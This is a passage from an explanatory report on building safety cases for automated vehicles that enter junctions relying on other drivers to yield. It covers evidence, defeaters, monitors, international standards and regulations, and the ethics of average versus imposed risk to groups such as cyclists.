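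A defeater is a reason why a claim might be false or its support might fail. Suppose a developer claims that over 90 per cent of drivers yield to a 5 m/s entry, because 37 of 40 recorded drivers did. A simulator study in which half the participants don't yield would count directly against the claim. A fault in the software that labelled the recordings would undermine the evidence. The count could also be accurate but misleading because of unrecorded waves, as in the earlier example.

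Engineers write defeaters into the case because people who have built a system tend to look for evidence that it works. They can answer a defeater with new evidence, a change to the design or a narrower claim. An unanswered defeater stays in the case as an open doubt, and whoever approves the release has to decide whether to accept it.

### A fragment for the junction

Suppose the top claim is that when the ego vehicle enters the junction ahead of a driver with priority, it exposes nobody to unreasonable risk. Five claims support it:

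| Claim | Main evidence | Strongest defeater |
|---|---|---|
| A backup manoeuvre exists until the other driver's response is visible | Worst-case proof, brake tests, log replay | A driver starts to yield, then stops yielding |
| The response model's error is bounded for the plans the planner selects | Errors measured on chosen plans, with real people responding | New encounters differ from the measured ones |
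| A monitor detects departures from the prediction in time | Timed tests with drivers scripted not to yield | The monitor and the response model fail together |
| No group of road users bears unacceptable added risk | Crash and hard-braking rates for each group | The people harmed are missing from the data |
| Engineers re-examine the case after each software change | Fresh tests and new error bounds for each release | Drivers change when the software hasn't |

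The 5 m/s entry fails the backup manoeuvre claim because the ego vehicle can no longer stop short by the time the driver has to brake. The safety filter therefore has to block that entry, which leaves the 2 m/s approach. At 2 m/s, the ego vehicle's last chance to stop comes 1.3 s after the driver's, and that interval has to cover every delay. If the software takes 0.3 s to detect the braking and the ego vehicle's brakes take 0.2 s to act, 0.8 s remains. Track tests can check these delays, and log replay can check that the ego vehicle stops when nobody yields.

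However, a driver can start to yield and then change their mind. Suppose the driver starts braking fully at 1.5 s, the last possible moment. When the ego vehicle has to commit, at 2.8 s, the human car is 1.2 m from the conflict area and still moving at 3.5 m/s. If the ego vehicle goes ahead and the driver then releases the brake, the human car enters the area at 3.15 s, just after the ego vehicle's front bumper does.

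Engineers can address this by making the ego vehicle wait at the edge until the human car has stopped, which adds little delay here because the driver stops at 3.5 s. A stopped driver can still set off again, so engineers also have to measure how often drivers do. By the rule of three, 3,000 independent yields without a restart would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

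Once the ego vehicle is in the junction, it relies on the response model's prediction that the other driver will stay put. Engineers can let the planner choose its plans, compare each prediction with what the driver did, and calculate a conformal bound from the errors. Chang and Ahmed did this with recordings, but here the drivers have to be responding to the ego vehicle itself, in a driving simulator or on the road with the backup manoeuvre in place. Separate bounds for cars, lorries and motorcycles, by day and by night, would take about 6,000 encounters for a miss rate of one in 1,000.

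Binny and Dixit found that a planner can invalidate these bounds by changing how people respond. Engineers should therefore freeze the planner's settings before measuring, block any plan outside the measured range, and discard the bounds when the settings change. They should also have the planner choose at random between waiting and creeping in some encounters, to account for hidden signals such as a wave.

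The monitor's alarm with a 1 m bound came too late when the ego vehicle entered at 5 m/s, but at 2 m/s it comes 1.65 s before the vehicle's last chance to stop. To claim that the monitor misses at most one wrong prediction in 1,000, engineers need to show that it catches 3,000 in a row. If the model is wrong in one entry in 100 and the vehicle makes 20 entries per 1,000 miles, collecting that many on the road takes 15 million miles. Testers can instead script drivers who don't yield, because the claim concerns only what happens after a prediction has failed. The scripts need to include drivers who slow down at first.

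The failure rates of the model and the monitor can be multiplied only if the monitor's miss rate was measured in the situations where the model is wrong. With 20,000 entries per million miles, one wrong prediction in 100 and one missed alarm in 1,000, multiplying gives 0.2 crashes per million miles, if every missed alarm leads to a crash. But suppose the model and the monitor rely on the same tracking software, which sometimes loses a car behind a parked van. If the monitor therefore misses one wrong prediction in ten, the rate is 20 crashes per million miles, nearly seven times the human rate that Liu and colleagues give for Michigan.

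Engineers can guard against this with a second monitor that has its own sensors and no response model. It only has to check whether the other car can still stop in the distance $d$ that remains. If the driver isn't braking and

$$\frac{v_H^2}{2 \times 5} \ge d$$

the ego vehicle stops. Testers can then hide cars or disable a sensor to find out whether the two monitors fail together.

An overall result can be weak evidence about a small group. If 2 per cent of 3,000 clean encounters involve cyclists, that is only 60 encounters, and the failure rate with cyclists could be as high as 5 per cent. Testers can stage more encounters with cyclists, but they can't correct for harm that nobody recorded. For example, Waymo's public comparison leaves out a driver who hits a car that braked for the ego vehicle. To count such harm, a developer would have to save the sensor data for several seconds after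 the vehicle enters a junction, count hard braking and collisions among everyone in view, and compare the results with those for human drivers entering the same junction.

**Changes after release.** A new release can introduce a fault, as seems to have happened with Waymo's school-bus defect. The change can be outside the planner. For example, if updated sensor software detects approaching cars 0.2 s sooner, the planner may accept more entries.

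Drivers' behaviour can also change without any update. Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles* describes an NHTSA proposal to standardise optional cyan lamps that show when a vehicle is driving itself. One member of the public commented that drivers who expect such a vehicle to be cautious may cut in front of it or force it to yield. This is only a prediction, but it fits the experiment in which people learned to get past a leader–follower planner.

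Engineers therefore need to measure driver behaviour and reopen the case when the measure crosses a threshold. Suppose the model predicts that 90 per cent of drivers yield. In 400 encounters, chance typically moves the observed share by about 1.5 percentage points, so a fall to 85 per cent would stand out. A busy fleet could collect that many encounters long before a change appeared in its crash totals.

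### Standards for developers

The American standard UL 4600 centres on the safety case. A developer must argue that the vehicle is safe, have the argument independently assessed, and track measures in service that would reveal a false claim. The argument must cover prediction and interaction with other road users, among other topics, so the standard does address reliance on others' responses. It sets no pass mark, however, so the developer has to justify how accurate the response model needs to be.

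ISO 21448 covers harm from a system that works as designed but whose design is inadequate, such as a response model that runs without a fault but wrongly predicts that another driver will yield. Engineers classify scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known, then try to reduce the risk from known hazards and search for unknown ones. This process applies to unexpected responses as much as to unexpected swerves, but it doesn't give engineers a way to tell whether a driver was responding to the automated vehicle or would have done the same thing anyway.

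Of these standards, IEEE 2846 deals most directly with other people's behaviour. It lists the assumptions about other road users that a safety model must include, such as how fast they may travel, how hard they may brake and how long they may take to respond, but it doesn't set the values. RSS uses assumptions of this kind. A learned response model is much harder to reduce to such a list because its predictions change with every candidate plan.

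### What regulators require

The United Nations rules on automated driving make a safety case part of vehicle approval. AFP's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that governments adopted them in June 2026 and that a UN official expects them to take effect in January 2027. Countries in a 1958 agreement will recognise one another's approvals. The United States, China and Canada backed the same rules under a 1998 agreement, which doesn't require mutual recognition. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulations, lists the version under the 1958 agreement as UN Regulation 185.

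A co-chair of the drafting group says in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. The vehicle must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Britain has proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), under which each manufacturer would explain how it applies that standard, for example with a reference driver or a set of behaviours. This choice could decide whether a vehicle meets the standard, because more crashes count as failures when the reference driver reacts faster.

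The UN rules touch on reliance on other drivers in a provision against unreasonably disrupting traffic. Proposed guidance from May 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), clarifies that normal interaction, such as using an on-ramp, is allowed even if it "may technically require" something of other road users. This is sensible, since a vehicle that never affected anyone could hardly join a busy road. But limiting disruption doesn't show that the other driver will respond.

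UN Regulation 79, an older rule covering steering assistance, gives a numerical example of the same difference. It treats a lane change as critical if a driver approaching from behind would have to brake harder than 3 m/s², starting 0.4 s after the manoeuvre begins. The 5 m/s entry at the junction would pass under that limit, because a driver who starts braking after 0.4 s needs only about 1.3 m/s² to arrive after the ego vehicle has gone. However, a driver who is looking at a phone and does not brake would still hit the ego vehicle.

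Regulators also require evidence that simulation results are credible. The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires developers to show what their simulation tools can do, how well the tools reproduce real data, how sound the algorithms are, what training users need, and whether the tools suit the task. The UN rules similarly require virtual testing tools to meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft rules, adds that authorities may demand audits, demonstrations or further tests.

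None of the five European questions is specifically about how simulated drivers respond to the ego vehicle. A traffic model that overestimates yielding because of unrecorded waves could therefore satisfy all five, so an assessor would also have to ask for a comparison with people in a driving simulator.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer with them than without them. The Department for Transport published a draft in June 2026 in *Automated vehicles* (2026). The draft uses the standard of a careful and competent driver, which is higher than that of the average driver because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. Parliament still has to approve the final version.

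Three of the ten draft principles are directly relevant to influence: vehicles should predict hazards, behave in ways that other road users understand, and interact safely with everyone, particularly those most at risk. The second would count against a planner that keeps its influence by being hard to understand, like the one that drivers found less predictable in the long simulator experiment. None of the principles specifies what a vehicle may assume about whether another person will give way.

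Under the tenth principle, developers who use data from human drivers to show that a vehicle is safe should use data that represents British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. This makes sense when human driving is the benchmark, but it could cause problems if developers apply it to response models. Those models need data on drivers who don't fit that description, because distracted drivers are the most likely to miss the ego vehicle's entry. The final text should distinguish between data used to set a standard for the vehicle's driving and data used to predict how other drivers will respond.

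### Waymo's release decisions

Waymo bases its release decisions on the absence of unreasonable risk, a phrase from the car industry's safety standards. ISO 26262, which covers faults in vehicle electronics, defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable in a given context by society's moral standards. A low crash rate is relevant to that judgement but isn't enough to decide it.

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how the company decides whether its vehicles are ready to drive in new conditions. Staff review the results of each safety method in turn and apply engineering judgement to the risks of that setting. After release, they monitor whether the vehicles meet the measures that the approval relied on. In *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), Favarò and other Waymo staff add that a developer has to justify its acceptance criteria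 as well as show that the vehicle meets them.

That addition matters for an influence-aware planner because a developer could meet every criterion on its list simply because none of them measures how often the vehicle forces someone to brake. Waymo's approach could include such a criterion and the five junction claims. But these papers explain the company's reasoning and don't supply the evidence for a particular release.

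### American plans for competency tests

The United States is planning something closer to a driving test. NHTSA wants to identify "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles, with tests to measure each one, Stillman reported in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* (July 2026). NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said manufacturers should be able to know "with certainty" whether a vehicle meets the requirements. The agency intends to seek public comment first and finish before President Trump's term ends. It is also funding a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for performance standards, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026).

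A pass mark is easier to enforce than an argument, and a developer can't use a persuasive argument to make up for a failed test. Influence is hard to test this way because a repeatable test normally uses another car that follows a script. If that car always brakes, a planner that depends on braking passes. If it never brakes, the test checks only the backup manoeuvre, not the response model. NHTSA could vary whether and when the car brakes, in fixed proportions and an order the developer doesn't know. This would still test how the vehicle reacts to mistakes, not how often it makes them on the road.

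American developers have few obligations to go further. In June 2026, NHTSA withdrew its proposal for a voluntary evaluation programme (Mondaq, *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The national strategy that followed in September creates no binding duties (Mondaq, *The Road Ahead For Driverless Vehicles*, 2026). NHTSA has suggested chapters on safety cases and behavioural competencies for possible guidance, according to a list of documents from an October meeting on the UN rules (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

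### Average risk and imposed risk

The claim that no group bears unacceptable added risk needs a limit, and people disagree about how to set it. One view is that the average crash rate should determine it. If automated vehicles injure fewer people per mile than human drivers, each month of delay allows injuries that they would have prevented. The British government uses a version of this argument against a standard higher than "careful and competent", because it expects that a higher standard would delay deployment and its safety benefits. The technology trade body techUK supports the same standard as the government in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*.

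The opposing view is that an average can fall while the vehicles put some people in more danger, including people who never agreed to share the road with them. Suppose that a city replaces its human drivers with automated vehicles:

| People injured per year | Human drivers | Automated vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Car occupants | 90 | 15 |
| Cyclists | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 35 |

Total injuries could fall by 65 per cent even as the number of cyclists hurt doubles. To prevent this, the British draft requires vehicles to avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users".

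An influence-aware planner can shift risk in the same way within a single manoeuvre. Suppose each bold entry saves the ego vehicle's passengers 5 s and one in 10,000 ends in a crash. The passengers then save about 14 hours in total for each crash, while the drivers who have to brake save no time but share the danger.

Defenders of the average reply that human drivers also edge out in front of people who never agreed to it, and that nobody could obtain everyone's consent. Edging out also saves time for the traffic behind the ego vehicle, and a car that never goes may tempt other drivers into risky overtaking. Defenders can also argue that a cap for every small group could keep a much safer vehicle off the road only because there is too little data to show that it meets the cap.

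Critics can answer that when a human driver pushes in dangerously, courts judge that manoeuvre, whatever the driver's lifetime record. By the same reasoning, a company shouldn't be able to offset an avoidable crash against crashes it prevented elsewhere. American regulators already judge some conduct without regard to average crash rates. Stumpf, in *'Public Trust Is Earned'*, quotes a July 2026 letter in which Morrison calls it "unacceptable" for automated vehicles to block ambulances or drive into emergency scenes.

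The limit could block a safety improvement if it takes the wrong form. The railway standard EN 50126 describes a rule that a new technology may raise anyone's annual risk of death by at most about 1 in 100,000. American roads kill roughly 12 people per 100,000 each year, so an automated fleet that replaced all human driving and was 80 per cent safer would still break that rule. People who judge safety by average risk would be right to object. A limit on how much each group's risk may rise above its present level would allow the improvement and still protect the cyclists in the table.

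Wording alone won't provide that protection. Clinch and Chamberlayne argue in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport* that vehicles should have to take active steps to minimise risk, whereas the British draft only requires them to "seek" to do so. Their wording is firmer, but neither version defines how much added risk is too much. The government rejected a numerical target partly because British fleets are too small to produce enough crash data, and because crash figures are available only after the vehicles are on the road.

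That objection is strong for crashes but weaker for forced braking, which happens far more often. Before release, a developer could commit to a limit on how often its vehicles make someone brake harder than 3 m/s². The limit would be no higher than the rate for careful human drivers at the same junctions, with separate figures for cyclists, motorcyclists and following drivers. A few hundred entries would be enough to detect a large excess over that limit, but the developer would still need crash records to establish whether less hard braking means fewer injuries.
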